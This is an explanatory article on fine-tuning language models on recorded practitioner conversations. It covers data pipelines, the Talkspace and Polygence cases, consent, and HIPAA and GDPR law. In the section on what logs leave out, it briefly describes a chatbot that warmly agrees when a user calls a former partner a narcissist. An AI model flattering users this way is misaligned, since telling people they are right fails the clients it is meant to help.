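# Fine-tuning language models on recorded conversations of practitioners: method, data, consent and the copying of poor practice

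## What training on practitioners' conversations involves

Therapists, doctors, tutors and support agents do much of their work by talking, and their employers often keep recordings or message histories. Some AI developers now train language models on these records. They take a model that already handles ordinary text well, show it real conversations up to the point where the professional spoke, and train it to produce what the professional said. They hope the model will learn some of the professional's judgement as well as the wording. Here, *practitioner* means any of these professionals, and *client* means anyone they serve, such as a patient, student, caller or customer.

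### How a model learns from examples

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned.

Developers train a *general model* in two stages. They first train it to predict a vast quantity of text from the web, books and code, which teaches it grammar, many facts and roughly how therapists and tutors talk. They then train it to follow instructions and behave as a helpful assistant. Habits from this second stage can get in the way of professional work. Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) point out in *TeachLM*, a report on a tutoring model, that the people who produced training examples for assistants were told to make answers as complete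 as possible in as few turns as possible (a turn is one uninterrupted contribution by one speaker). A tutor who holds back the answer so that the student tries first does nearly the opposite.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues the training on a much smaller set of example replies and raises the probability of each one. When the examples come from practitioners, the input is the conversation so far and the example reply is what the practitioner said next. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions*, a survey of language models in mental health, credit SFT with teaching a model the patterns and structure of counselling talk. They also warn that it can amplify biases in the dataset and make a model worse on conversations unlike the ones it trained on. Some developers update every weight, while others use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves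 the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them, using much less computing power. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own replies, and its weights are adjusted according to the scores those replies receive.

### What counts as a practitioner log

A *practitioner log* is a recording, transcript or message history of a real conversation between a practitioner and a client. Other kinds of dialogue data can look much the same in a file.

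| Kind of data | Who produced the professional's turns | Who produced the client's turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practitioner log | A practitioner at work | A real client |
| Chatbot log | A language model | A real user |
| Dialogue written for training | A paid writer or actor, sometimes an expert | A paid writer or actor |
| Synthetic dialogue | A language model | A language model |

*AI model training and fine-tuning* (Doyle, 2025), a help page from the customer support software company Intercom, explains that the company trains the models behind its chatbot Fin only on conversations that involve Fin, not on those between human agents and customers. A reader could assume otherwise, because Intercom advertises the models as trained on millions of support interactions.

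Conversations with a chatbot also differ from conversations with a person. Polygence, an online company that pairs students with expert tutors for research projects, has records of both. Perczel and colleagues, two of whom run the company, found that students produced 29.9% of the words with a human tutor and 10.5% with a tutor built on GPT-4. The students' turns were about equally long in both (23.4 and 25.5 words), so the gap is mostly because GPT-4 wrote more than the human tutors did.

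Invented clients are less like real ones. When a general model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, played the student opposite GPT-4, it averaged 66.1 words a turn, more than twice what real students wrote, and asked many more questions. Developers can make invented clients more realistic by basing them on real material. *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025), for example, presents a corpus of therapy conversations that language models wrote from real client profiles and psychological questionnaires, though the models still made up the clients' words. People paid to play clients can also produce poor data. Perczel and colleagues report that Google's LearnLM team, which works on tutoring models, hired contractors to impersonate students and found the results too noisy for training.

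### Skill that practitioners cannot write down

The obvious alternative to training on logs is a prompt, meaning written instructions that a general model receives before the conversation starts. Prompts are inexpensive, anyone can revise them, and they need no client records. The argument for training on logs is that instructions cannot convey the skill. Much of what a good practitioner does depends on judging when to ask, when to wait and when to withhold an answer. People can do this well without being able to state a rule for it, and such knowledge is usually called *tacit*. *Toward Clinically Grounded LLMs* (Reed and Clarke, 2026), written for the therapy company SonderMind, gives the example of a therapist who notices that the problem a client describes isn't the real problem.

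A log records the results of these decisions even when nobody can explain them, though the record is imperfect. A transcript shows that the tutor asked a question and stopped there, but it includes a long silence only if the transcriber marks it.

Polygence tried prompting first. In early 2024, a dedicated team built PolyPilot, a GPT-4 tutor for research projects. The team divided a project into five stages, from collecting the student's background and interests to presenting the finished work, and wrote a prompt for each. As the team added instructions for new situations, the prompts soon grew to between 500 and 1,000 words, and GPT-4 did not follow all of the instructions. The team then split the stages into smaller steps with prompts of 200 to 300 words, which helped, but the teaching remained limited. Next, it brought in human tutors to check each student's progress before the student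 moved on. This also helped but did not fix the underlying problems.

Seventy-one students used the product. The model met even plain requirements, such as varying the number of questions or avoiding long blocks of text, only some of the time. The team then tried newer models (GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and a retrieval system that gave the model examples of good tutoring. By early 2025 it had concluded that prompting could not bring a model up to the standard of a human tutor.

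This may not generalise far. PolyPilot is one product, its models are now old, and Perczel and colleagues report no controlled test of its prompts against a fine-tuned tutor. Polygence also owns the recordings needed for fine-tuning, which may give it a reason to favour that method. SonderMind describes a similar limit to prompting with a later model. Its AI companion, Sonder, entered beta in December 2025 on a heavily prompted frontier model, and Reed and Clarke write that prompts and guardrails constrained the model at the edges without changing its default behaviour. They give no figures, and SonderMind also has session data it could use for fine-tuning.

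Google's LearnLM team took nearly the opposite approach. After fine-tuning its own tutoring model, it turned to making general models better at following whatever teaching instructions a teacher or developer writes. It did this partly because base models improve so fast that a fine-tuned one is expensive to keep current, and partly because it had found ideal tutoring behaviour prohibitively difficult to define. The second reason is a problem for both approaches, because if nobody can define good tutoring well enough to write it in a prompt, it is also hard to check that a given log contains it.

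### From flight simulators to conversation

The idea of learning tacit skill from records is older than language models. According to Urbančič and Bratko (1995), in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja*, the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie proposed it for controlling machines and named it *behavioural cloning*. He started from the observation that people have trouble putting this kind of skill into explicit rules. Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, report that a program can still construct rules that behave much like the expert, given a large enough sample of the expert's actions. A cloning program learns to act by predicting what a demonstrator did in each situation, with no measure of whether the demonstrator was right.

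*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes an early test in a flight simulator. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, and the simulator logged the state of the aircraft whenever the pilot moved a control, about 90,000 events in all. A learning program then built decision trees (branching series of if-then tests) to map the state of the aircraft to a control movement. The researchers trained on one pilot at a time because pilots did the same thing in different ways. For example, a pilot can hold an altitude with the throttle or with the elevators. The resulting clones flew very smoothly, apparently because the program pruned away the pilots' stray movements and corrections as noise.

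Pruning removes what is inconsistent, so it would leave in a bad habit that a pilot repeated on every flight, which would look the same as skill in the data. The clones also had no representation of a goal, only of which movement went with which situation, and they could fail entirely in situations outside the recordings.

*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) describes training a neural network called ALVINN on a human driver's responses to the road. In under five minutes, it learned to steer a modified Chevrolet van at up to 20 miles per hour. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes the original version, which trained on simulated road images instead.

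Conversation fits the same scheme if the situation is the talk so far and the action is the next reply. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained a network on about 30 million tokens of IT helpdesk chats in which specialists walked customers through computer problems. The network picked up the helpdesk manner. In one sample session, it asked a user with a connection problem about the operating system and the error message, and helped the user log in. In another, the user said the machine ran Linux, and a few lines later the network asked whether it ran Windows XP or Windows 7. It also offered to take remote control of the computer, as a specialist might, though it could not do so. Vinyals and Le acknowledged that predicting the next reply does not capture the real purpose of conversation, which is usually longer-term.

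Wang, Mujib and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt with therapy in *An Evaluation of Generative Pre-Training Model-based Therapy Chatbot for Caregivers*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small forerunner of today's models, on transcripts of sessions between therapists and people caring for a relative with dementia. They started with 306 transcripts and removed duplicates and sessions outside the main therapy, which left 179 sessions for training and 60 for testing.

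Fine-tuning shortened the model's average reply from 75 words to 18, close to the therapists' average of 14. When one caregiver described growing close to a brother, the therapist said "That's great" and the fine-tuned model produced "Wow!", while the original model produced a rambling paragraph. But the share of replies with no English words, such as strings of question marks, rose from 5.8% to 40.6%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was the broken sentences of transcribed speech, which look little like the tidy web text GPT-2 was first trained on. The training set was also very small, at under 7 megabytes.

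Both versions of the model sounded less positive than the therapists, but the comparison favoured the therapists because the researchers had chosen test exchanges in which the therapist used an encouraging word such as "good" or "nice". A reply can also be the right length, use real words and sound cheerful but still be bad therapy, and Wang and colleagues called their measures preliminary for this sort of reason.

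### Current systems and what the logs leave out

In therapy, SonderMind fine-tunes Sonder on the techniques and conversational structure it extracts from its clinicians' sessions, not on the transcripts themselves. In medicine, AMIE, Google's research system for diagnostic conversation, learned partly from transcripts of real consultations. In tutoring, Polygence trained TeachLM on its archive of more than 100,000 hours of one-to-one work between tutors and students. In customer support, the Chinese delivery and local-services company Meituan runs WOWService. *Higher Satisfaction, Lower Cost* (LongCat Interaction Team, 2025) reports that the system's fine-tuning data includes conversations between human agents and customers.

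All four inherit a difficulty from the flight simulator. A log shows what the practitioner said, but seldom whether it was a good thing to say. Reed and Clarke describe a chatbot user who calls a former partner a narcissist and gets warm agreement. A human practitioner could give the same reply. It reads as support but may not help the client, and most people reading the transcript would not notice anything wrong.

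Perczel and colleagues concede that tutoring has no universally accepted standard of good practice to check a reply against. Results come too late and are too coarse to replace one. More than 80% of completed Polygence projects end in something the student can show, such as a paper or a podcast, but one cannot tell from a finished podcast which of the tutor's several hundred turns helped and which the student had to work around. Plain supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of all these turns, whether or not they helped.

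## Permission to use the records

More than one party has a claim to the practitioner logs that a developer wants to train on. The client disclosed the private facts, and the practitioner supplied the skill and many of the words. A platform or an employer usually holds the file and writes the terms that the other two accept.

Clients normally accept a privacy policy when they open an account, and they may also hear a notice that a call is being recorded. Practitioners sign an employment contract or accept a platform's terms. The platform mostly has to satisfy its own lawyers that both groups have agreed to the use of the records, or that the law does not require their agreement.

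A client can agree to a recording for one purpose while the vendor's terms allow another. Mental health providers increasingly use AI tools that record visits (The Markup, *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits*, 2026), and some of these tools write the therapist's notes. According to Jacobin's *Your Therapist's Notes Could Become Fodder For AI* (2025), note-taking companies have terms that allow therapy records to be sold and used to train other AI products, and therapists who sign up may not know it. Other vendors rule this out. In WNYC's *Therapists are using AI to take notes*, one vendor's representative says that the company deletes the audio immediately and does not train on what clients say. A client is unlikely to know which kind of contract the therapist accepted.

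Developers can also get recordings from clients without the practitioner's knowledge. WHYY's *The future of AI-powered therapy is here and mostly unregulated* describes an anonymous website that paid people in therapy $50 for 45 minutes of clear audio from their sessions. Jessica Jackson, who chairs the American Psychological Association's Mental Health Technology Committee, said that clients were taping sessions without telling their therapists. Nobody knew who the buyer was, but she and her colleagues assumed that the audio was being used to train a language model. The clients had agreed to provide the recordings, but the therapists had no chance to consent, even though their technique was presumably part of what made the audio valuable.

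### Talkspace and Tee

Talkspace is an American company that offers therapy largely through text messages. The messages are already a transcript, so nobody has to decide to record a session. According to Proof News' April 2026 investigation, *Woman's Talkspace Therapy App Sessions Exposed in Court*, chief executive Jon Cohen told an investment conference in 2025 that the archive held 8 billion words, 140 million messages and 6.2 million assessments.

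Cohen has told investors what the archive is for. On a 2025 earnings call, covered in Fierce Healthcare's *Talkspace boosts AI investments, plans to build out behavioral health LLMs*, he said that Talkspace was building language models for mental health. The company described the source as its own de-identified clinical data from 12 years of therapy. De-identification means removing or altering details that could show whom a record is about. In a March interview with the investment bank TD Cowen (2026), Cohen said the company was fine-tuning a model on its database, on top of other language models. He defended this on safety grounds, arguing that general chatbots keep people engaged by telling them they are right and were not trained on mental health data.

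Talkspace released the product, Tee, on June 9, 2026, and sells it to adults for $19.99 a month after a free week. The company describes Tee as a fine-tuned language model with clinicians watching for signs of risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in a profile based partly on an interview with Cohen, reports that the training material was about 450 million pieces of data, including diagnoses, treatment goals and appointment notes. This count differs from the figure of 140 million messages. Some of the training data came from practitioner logs, but none of these accounts includes the share that came from therapists' own messages or whether the model was trained to predict what a therapist would write next.

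Talkspace's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company to use clients' chat transcripts, audio, video and shared documents "to build, modify, and develop new products, features, and Services." A section on machine learning covers matching clients with therapists, giving therapists insights and drafting their notes, but doesn't mention a chatbot that the company might sell to the public. Talkspace tells clients who are uncomfortable with how it uses their information, "please do not use the Services." It is stricter about university research, and promises to ask for written authorisation before a study discloses a client's protected health information.

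Proof News reported that residents of the European Union can opt out of some processing, while the policy offers US residents nothing similar. Talkspace's *Notice of US State Privacy Rights* (2025) lets residents of some states opt out of targeted advertising and of the sale or sharing of personal information, but it excludes information covered by medical privacy law, which includes the therapy messages. The company also reserves the right to de-identify personal information and disclose the result to others. Clients anywhere can ask Talkspace to delete their data, subject to legal exceptions, but deletion does not undo training that has already happened.

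The policy quoted here dates from July 2025, but the archive goes back to the company's early years. In 2022 three US senators asked Talkspace about its use of client data. Senator Warren's office (2022) cited former employees who claimed that the company treated transcripts of treatment as another resource to be mined. According to Proof News, John Reilly, the chief legal officer, replied that data related to treatment was "strictly used for therapeutic purposes". A tool that makes suggestions to therapists might fit that description, but a subscription chatbot that the company itself does not call therapy fits it less well. A client who wrote to a therapist in 2022 could reasonably have relied on Reilly's narrower promise.

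The company and its critics disagree on several points at once:

| Issue | Talkspace's position | Critics' position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | Users consented to share the data, in the words of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce profile | People click through terms without the explanation of risks that a therapist would give (Jodi Halpern, psychiatrist and bioethicist) |
| Anonymity | The company de-identifies the data and complies with medical privacy law | Others can re-identify anonymised data, and the law gives too little protection (Tori Noble, Electronic Frontier Foundation) |
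| Keeping full transcripts | A large clinical database makes a safer model than a general chatbot | Therapists traditionally keep a few sentences of notes, so a full transcript creates a new exposure (Linda Michaels, Psychotherapy Action Network) |
| Effect on therapists | AI extends clinicians' reach and does not replace them | Companies could ultimately be aiming to replace therapists (Michaels) |

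The critics have the stronger case on consent, at least on the published wording. A client who accepts a clause about new products has hardly agreed to a specific use that the clause does not name. The policy does mention clients' "chat sharing preferences" without explaining what they control, so some clients may have had a more specific choice than the rest of the document suggests, which could help the company's case. The dispute over anonymity remains largely unsettled. Noble's point is about anonymised data in general and does not rest on a test of Talkspace's archive, and the company's public statements do not describe how it removed identifying details.

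Proof News began its investigation with a different issue, the appearance of one client's messages in court. A nurse practitioner lost her job in 2021 while nearly nine months pregnant, and talked about it with a therapist on Talkspace, a benefit from the same employer. She later sued for pregnancy discrimination, and her therapist agreed to testify for her. The employer's lawyers then subpoenaed her Talkspace records and obtained her messages with the therapist. The judge ruled for the employer. Reilly told Proof News that Talkspace did not produce the transcripts and that only the client had access to them at the time. In *What’s Happening With All Your Therapy App Messages?*, the reporter, Annie Gilbertson, explained to Hepburn that lawyers can require a person to log in and supply the records.

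No language model was involved, and better de-identification of the training data would not have helped, because the client's account has to show her own messages. The case is evidence of the danger of keeping word-for-word records at all. It is relevant to training only indirectly, because a company that wants to train on old messages has a reason to keep them.

Talkspace's chatbot, Tee, now produces a new set of records from its conversations with clients. Under Talkspace's *Tee Privacy Policy* (2026), updated in November, outside AI providers such as OpenAI and Google may not train on what users write, and Talkspace must get explicit permission before sending those providers personal information. Talkspace's contracts with the providers do not settle what Talkspace itself may do with the conversations.

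### How other developers ask

Polygence, the tutoring company behind TeachLM, combines terms of use with two further steps. Perczel and colleagues report that the dataset leaves out people who opted out, and that everyone on a call is notified at the start that it is being recorded. Unlike a policy accepted once at sign-up, the notice reaches both the tutor and the student every time. But someone who hears that a call is being recorded may assume the recording is for the student to review the lesson. Whether participants understood that a model would learn from it depends on what was in the terms and whether they read them.

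Slingshot AI trained a general model on more than 900,000 hours of transcripts to build its therapy chatbot, Ash. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, write that the data came "with permission by those receiving care" at a range of US providers, which de-identified it before sharing it. On its face this is a stronger arrangement than Talkspace's, since the clients gave permission and identifiable records never reached the developer. But the paper does not reproduce what the clients read, explain whether they could refuse and still get treatment, or mention permission from the therapists.

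A developer that asks people separately for permission can still obtain records. Hull and colleagues report a study of Ash users in which 286 of 299 participants had transcripts that they had agreed to let researchers analyse for therapeutic technique. But these participants had already volunteered for a study, so the figure is a poor guide to whether ordinary clients would agree to the use of their human therapist's records.

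An older dispute shows that people may not accept a new use of data even when the data has been anonymised. Crisis Text Line is an American non-profit whose trained volunteers text with people in crisis. It set up a for-profit company, Loris, to sell software that helps customer-service agents handle difficult conversations, and gave Loris anonymised data from crisis conversations. Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022. Crisis Text Line answered that it had removed identifying details and that its terms disclosed the sharing. Within days, after heavy criticism, it stopped sharing the data and asked Loris to delete what it had received.

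Much of the anger was about what the conversations were used for. Someone who texts a suicide line might accept that the service studies the conversation to answer the next person better, and still object to it helping a retailer calm its customers. A person in acute distress is also in no state to read the clause in Crisis Text Line's terms that the service could cite as permission.

### US medical privacy law

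The main US law on medical privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors who handle records for them. It generally doesn't cover a tutoring company or a shop's call centre. Talkspace tells US clients that HIPAA protects their therapy data.

The rule covers health information that identifies someone or could reasonably do so. Once a provider has de-identified a record to the rule's standard, the Privacy Rule no longer applies to it, and the provider can use it, share it or sell it without asking the patient. Turning identifiable records into de-identified ones is itself a permitted use, so that step needs no consent either. A provider can meet the standard in one of two ways:

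- **Safe harbor.** The provider removes 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient and to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The list includes names, most geographic detail below the level of a state, dates more precise than a year, phone numbers, email addresses, record numbers and voice prints. The provider must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the person.
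- **Expert determination.** Someone with suitable statistical knowledge analyses the data, concludes that the risk of a recipient identifying anyone is very small, and documents the reasons.

Companies like the first route because it is a checklist, but it suits a table of diagnoses better than a conversation, where the story itself may identify the client. A colleague might recognise a client from an account of an unusual accident at a small workplace, even if the account contained nothing on the list. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce notes that some legal observers doubt whether AI tools like Tee fully meet HIPAA's de-identification requirements.

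Talkspace says that its training data is de-identified and used with consent. Under HIPAA, de-identification is enough if it is done well, so critics of the clickthrough consent may be right about the ethics without having found a breach of HIPAA. If the de-identification fails, however, a general clause in a privacy policy falls far short of the signed, specific authorisation that HIPAA requires for uses it does not otherwise permit.

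A note-taking company that handles records for a therapist also needs permission in its contract with the therapist before it can de-identify those records for its own purposes. A therapist can give this permission unknowingly by accepting the terms that Jacobin describes without reading them.

HIPAA gives extra protection to "psychotherapy notes", which are notes in which a mental health professional documents or analyses what was said in a session. They qualify only if the professional keeps them separate from the rest of the medical record. The definition excludes medication records, session times, test results and summaries of diagnosis, treatment plan or progress. A message history that a platform stores automatically probably does not qualify, because it is the conversation itself and not the therapist's notes on it. A therapist's private notes on a session can therefore have stronger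 protection than a full transcript of it.

Most uses of psychotherapy notes need the client's written authorisation. One exception allows a provider to use them in its own programmes for training mental health students and practitioners under supervision. The drafters had human trainees in mind, and it would be hard to argue that the exception covers training a language model.

Other US rules could matter where HIPAA does not apply. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, warned in February 2024 that a company could break the law by quietly changing its terms so that it can train AI on data it already holds, such as a platform's archive of old recordings. California legislators have considered a bill that would require platforms to obtain consent before recording therapy sessions, but it had not passed when Gilbertson discussed it with Hepburn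 in the summer of 2026.

### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data of every kind, so it covers tutoring and customer support as well as therapy. It treats the practitioner's recorded words as the practitioner's personal data too. It prohibits processing health data unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and providing healthcare, but the healthcare exception covers the treatment and does not obviously extend to building a product from recordings of the treatment.

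A company also needs a general legal basis. AI developers often prefer "legitimate interests", which involves weighing the company's interest against the rights of the people in the data. This may be enough for ordinary support calls, but it isn't enough for therapy records, because legitimate interests are not among the exceptions for health data. Talkspace lists consent, its agreement with the user and legitimate interests among its legal bases for European users, but its main policy does not match each basis to a use.

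The GDPR also requires a company to collect data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, the company must consider how closely the old and new purposes are linked, the relationship in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, what could happen to the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. A support firm that trains a model to answer the same customers' questions could plausibly argue that the two purposes are compatible. Crisis Text Line's arrangement with Loris would have been much harder to defend under this test.

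Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, just as de-identified data falls outside HIPAA, but the GDPR has no equivalent of HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers to remove. Data counts as anonymous under the GDPR if nobody could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that the same data can be personal data for one holder but not for another. A platform that strips names from its transcripts but keeps the original accounts can often match the two, so the transcripts would still be personal data for the platform even if a recipient could not identify anyone.

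The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed AI models in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It wrote that a developer who claims a model is anonymous has to show that the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from it, or obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant. It isn't enough that the model consists of numbers. The Board also wrote that if a developer trained a model on data it had no right to use, this could affect whether later use of the model is lawful, unless the developer had made the model anonymous. A company that buys a finished model therefore has a reason to ask where its training data came from.

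In its opinion, the Board expressly left out the special rules on health data and the test for compatible purposes, the two parts of the GDPR that matter most for client records in therapy and medicine. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that would confirm legitimate interests as a possible basis for AI development and allow some sensitive data to remain in a training set after reasonable efforts to remove it. The European Parliament and the member states must agree before the amendments become law. Even as proposed, they would do little for a company training on therapy transcripts, because the company wants the sensitive material in its dataset.

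### Lawsuits over recorded conversations

Much of the litigation in the United States relies instead on wiretapping laws. California, for instance, requires everyone on a confidential call to consent to its recording. The central question for AI companies is whether their software counts as a tool of the business the customer called, like a tape recorder, or as an outsider listening in.

In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies including Verizon and Hulu sued over Google software that transcribed their calls and suggested replies to the agents. Google argued that the software was only a tool. In February 2025 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case. The judge reasoned that it was enough at that stage that Google could use the calls to improve its AI models, whether or not it did. On this reading, a vendor takes on legal risk by reserving the right to train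 on customers' calls.

Similar claims have been made about meeting software. Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* discusses litigation claiming that Otter.ai trained its transcription tool on users' conversations, and a complaint alleging that a Granola note-taking bot joined video calls without the participants' knowledge. In medicine, a San Diego patient sued the hospital group Sharp HealthCare in November 2025, alleging that an AI note-taker recorded his appointment without his consent and that his medical record wrongly stated he had agreed. His complaint is mainly about the recording and where the audio went, and less about training.

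These are allegations and early rulings about whether a company could lawfully listen. They do not establish what a therapist's client or a tutor's student must know before a developer trains on a lawfully made recording.

### Whether recording changes therapy

Some therapists think that no form of consent would solve the problem. Shedler, in *Why AI Can't Replicate Psychotherapy*, argues that clients reveal themselves only under complete confidentiality, and that uploading a session to a company's database destroys that confidentiality even if the client agrees. He says good therapists know this, so they will refuse to take part and will not even ask their clients. That leaves only therapists who are poorly trained or who offer something closer to guided self-help, so he concludes that a model trained on such data can learn only mediocre therapy.

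The argument contains two independent claims. The first, about selection, is that expert therapists never let anyone record them. That is too strong to be true, since the psychologist Carl Rogers recorded sessions and published a complete transcript of one client's therapy in 1942. Jackson told WHYY that recording was part of her own training, with the client's consent to very specific conditions and with the audio available only to other therapists in training. Her example is weaker evidence against the claim, because the recordings she describes are of students, which is the kind of selection Shedler complains about. A client who lets a supervisor hear a recording may also refuse to let a company use it in a product.

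Selection also works differently on a text platform. Talkspace stores everyone's messages, so its therapists did not each decide whether to be recorded. The archive may over-represent therapists willing to work by text, but it doesn't necessarily exclude the good ones among them.

Shedler also claims that people talk differently when they know that a company will reuse what they say. This is plausible, though he offers no measurements. Clients who fully understand the reuse may hold back, and the logs would then contain guarded conversations, while those who clicked through a policy without reading it may talk freely but have barely consented. A developer could reduce the problem by asking for permission after treatment has ended, when the client knows what the record contains and the request can no longer affect what they said. The developer would lose some data, because some clients would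 refuse and others would be hard to reach.

### Practitioners' consent and pay

The last objection concerns the practitioners. A therapist or support agent was paid to help one client at a time. The employer then uses the same words to build a product that might do part of the job, and pays the practitioner nothing more. The volunteers at Crisis Text Line were not paid at all. Unions have begun to bargain over the use of AI to replace workers. Proof News reports that therapists at Kaiser Permanente, a large American insurer and healthcare provider, went on strike in March 2026 after the company refused to prohibit AI tools from replacing them.

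In the companies' defense, Cohen says that AI extends clinicians' reach, and Talkspace does employ clinicians to respond when Tee flags a risk. If demand for help far exceeds the supply of therapists, a chatbot might mostly serve people who would otherwise have had nobody. Under US copyright law, an employer normally owns what its employees write as part of their job, while independent contractors generally keep the rights in their writing unless a contract transfers them. Talkspace uses both, so its therapists may not all have the same rights, and much depends on the contracts they signed.

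Human trainees have always learned from experienced colleagues without paying them, but each trainee becomes just one more practitioner with limited hours. A model can hold thousands of conversations at once, and its owner collects the fee for each. If the practitioners had known this when they typed their replies, some would have asked for a share or declined to take part.

Paying practitioners would require some record of who contributed what, and privacy measures can make that record harder to keep. Before training, Polygence removed tutors' identities, personal background, education and opinions from its transcripts because some tutors have public profiles on its site. This protects the tutors from exposure, but it also makes it hard to work out later whose teaching the model was trained on, unless the company keeps a separate, secure list linking transcripts to tutors.

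## Turning recordings into training data

Supervised fine-tuning needs text divided into examples. Message-based services such as Talkspace already have text, but most tutors, doctors and telephone agents work aloud. Recordings of their conversations can include interruptions, unfinished sentences and references to something on a shared screen. Someone has to transcribe each recording, decide who said what and tidy the result, and each step changes what the model can learn.

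### From sound to text

Perczel and colleagues describe how Polygence turns recordings into training data for TeachLM. The company first narrows its archive to projects in which a student stayed with one tutor throughout. It uses Zoom recordings that store each person's microphone on a separate track.

Software matches the display name on each track to a known tutor or student. It then combines the two tracks and trims the silence at either end, because transcription programs can invent words during long gaps. A commercial service from ElevenLabs transcribes the combined file. It captures the words accurately, including "um" and "uh", but doesn't reliably identify who is speaking.

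Those guesses matter more for training than for an ordinary transcript. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to say anything labelled as the tutor's speech, so if a student's wrong answer gets that label, the model learns to give that answer as a tutor. Polygence uses the separate tracks to correct the labels. Software detects when each microphone picked up speech, then assigns each utterance to the person whose speech overlaps it most. A developer with only a mixed recording, such as one from a single microphone in a clinic room, has to tell the speakers apart by voice and will probably make more mistakes.

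Transcription software also drops a stretch of speech now and then. Polygence therefore generates several transcripts of a session and has Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from Google, choose the best one. Gemini then cleans the transcript:

1. It corrects punctuation and grammar.
2. It removes short acknowledgements that interrupt the flow, such as "yeah", "gotcha" and "uh-huh".
3. It removes or rewords the tutor's personal stories, references to the tutor's identity or body, and details specific to Polygence.
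4. It smooths the text and merges consecutive utterances by the same person, so that tutor and student strictly alternate.

People then spot-check the results. The last step is usually to split the transcript into training examples, one for each of the practitioner's turns. The input is everything before that turn, or as much of it as fits, and the turn itself is the reply the model learns to produce. Polygence's sessions average 150 to 160 turns, about half of them the tutor's, so one session could yield 75 examples or more.

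### A worked example

In this invented exchange, a student is planning an experiment on whether caffeine speeds up people's reactions. The tutor asks, "So, um, what would you compare the coffee group with?" The student murmurs "yeah" and thinks for six seconds. The tutor hints, "Like, who doesn't get any caffeine?" The student answers, "Oh, people who, uh, who drink decaf? 'Cause then they don't know which one they got." The tutor says, "Right. In my PhD we forgot that and had to redo the whole thing. So what would you measure?"

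The transcription service returns the words in order but attributes the line about decaf to the tutor. The microphone tracks show that the student said it, so the software reassigns it to the student. Gemini then deletes the fillers, along with the student's "yeah", which looks like an acknowledgement. This leaves the tutor's question and the hint next to each other, so Gemini merges them into one turn. It also cuts the sentence about the PhD, because the fine-tuned model will not have a PhD.

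In the finished example, the input ends with the tutor asking, "What would you compare the coffee group with? Who doesn't get any caffeine?" and the student replying, "People who drink decaf, because then they don't know which one they got." The model learns to reply, "Right. So what would you measure?"

The cleaned transcript reads well and stays close to what was said, but it puts the tutor's question and hint in a single turn. In the original, the tutor asked the question, waited, and gave the hint only when the student seemed stuck. The merged turn is also the target reply in an earlier training example, so a model trained on many like it could learn to give hints without waiting. Merging also makes the tutor look worse on one of Polygence's own measures, the number of questions in a turn that contains any. Human tutors average about 1.5, while general models often ask three or four.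 Perczel and colleagues note that cleaning slightly shifted the human tutors' scores on their measures. A developer could keep some of the timing by merging utterances only when the gap between them is short.

The tutor's story also had a purpose, since it admitted a mistake and explained why the decaf mattered. In 195 completed Polygence projects, building rapport took up to a quarter of the first session and up to a tenth of the last. The company has good reason to remove such stories, because a model can't honestly claim to have done a PhD, but removing them also removes some of the ways the tutors built rapport.

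Cleaning too little has its own cost: raw speech may be why Wang and colleagues' therapy model produced strings of question marks.

### Google's 98,919 clinic visits

Google licensed existing transcripts to train AMIE, its diagnostic system. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu et al., 2024) describes a de-identified set of 98,919 in-person visits to more than 1,000 US clinicians over ten years. The visits cover 51 specialties and 168 conditions and reasons for visiting, including type 2 diabetes, asthma and depression. They average 149.8 turns, and the middle half have between 75 and 196. Each transcript comes with the patient's demographics, the reason for the visit and whether the diagnosis was new.

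The team used only conversations between doctors and patients, with no nurses or other speakers, and deleted transcribers' marks such as "[LAUGHING]" and "[INAUDIBLE]". It trained the model on 89,027 visits and kept the other 9,892 for checking it, with a similar mix of conditions and visit reasons in both sets. If doctors took half the turns, the training visits contain about 6.7 million replies from doctors.

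Deleting "[INAUDIBLE]" from a transcript can do more harm than deleting a laugh, which loses only a little tone, because it removes the only sign that words are missing. For example, "Take two [INAUDIBLE] before bed" becomes "Take two before bed", which looks like a complete instruction.

Tu and colleagues say that transcripts like these are not enough on their own because they cover too few conditions and are noisy. The almost 100,000 visits covered 168 conditions and visit reasons, which is a small part of medicine. Another 100,000 ordinary visits would not have helped much, since clinics keep seeing the same common complaints. To fill the gaps, the team generated simulated consultations using several disease lists, one of which has 18,455 less common conditions.

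Tu and colleagues use "noise" to mean slang, jargon, sarcasm, interruptions, ungrammatical sentences and implicit references. An editor can correct the grammar, but implicit references are harder to fix. For example, if a doctor looks at a rash and says "that's much better", the transcript won't mention the rash.

### Letting a model rewrite the visits

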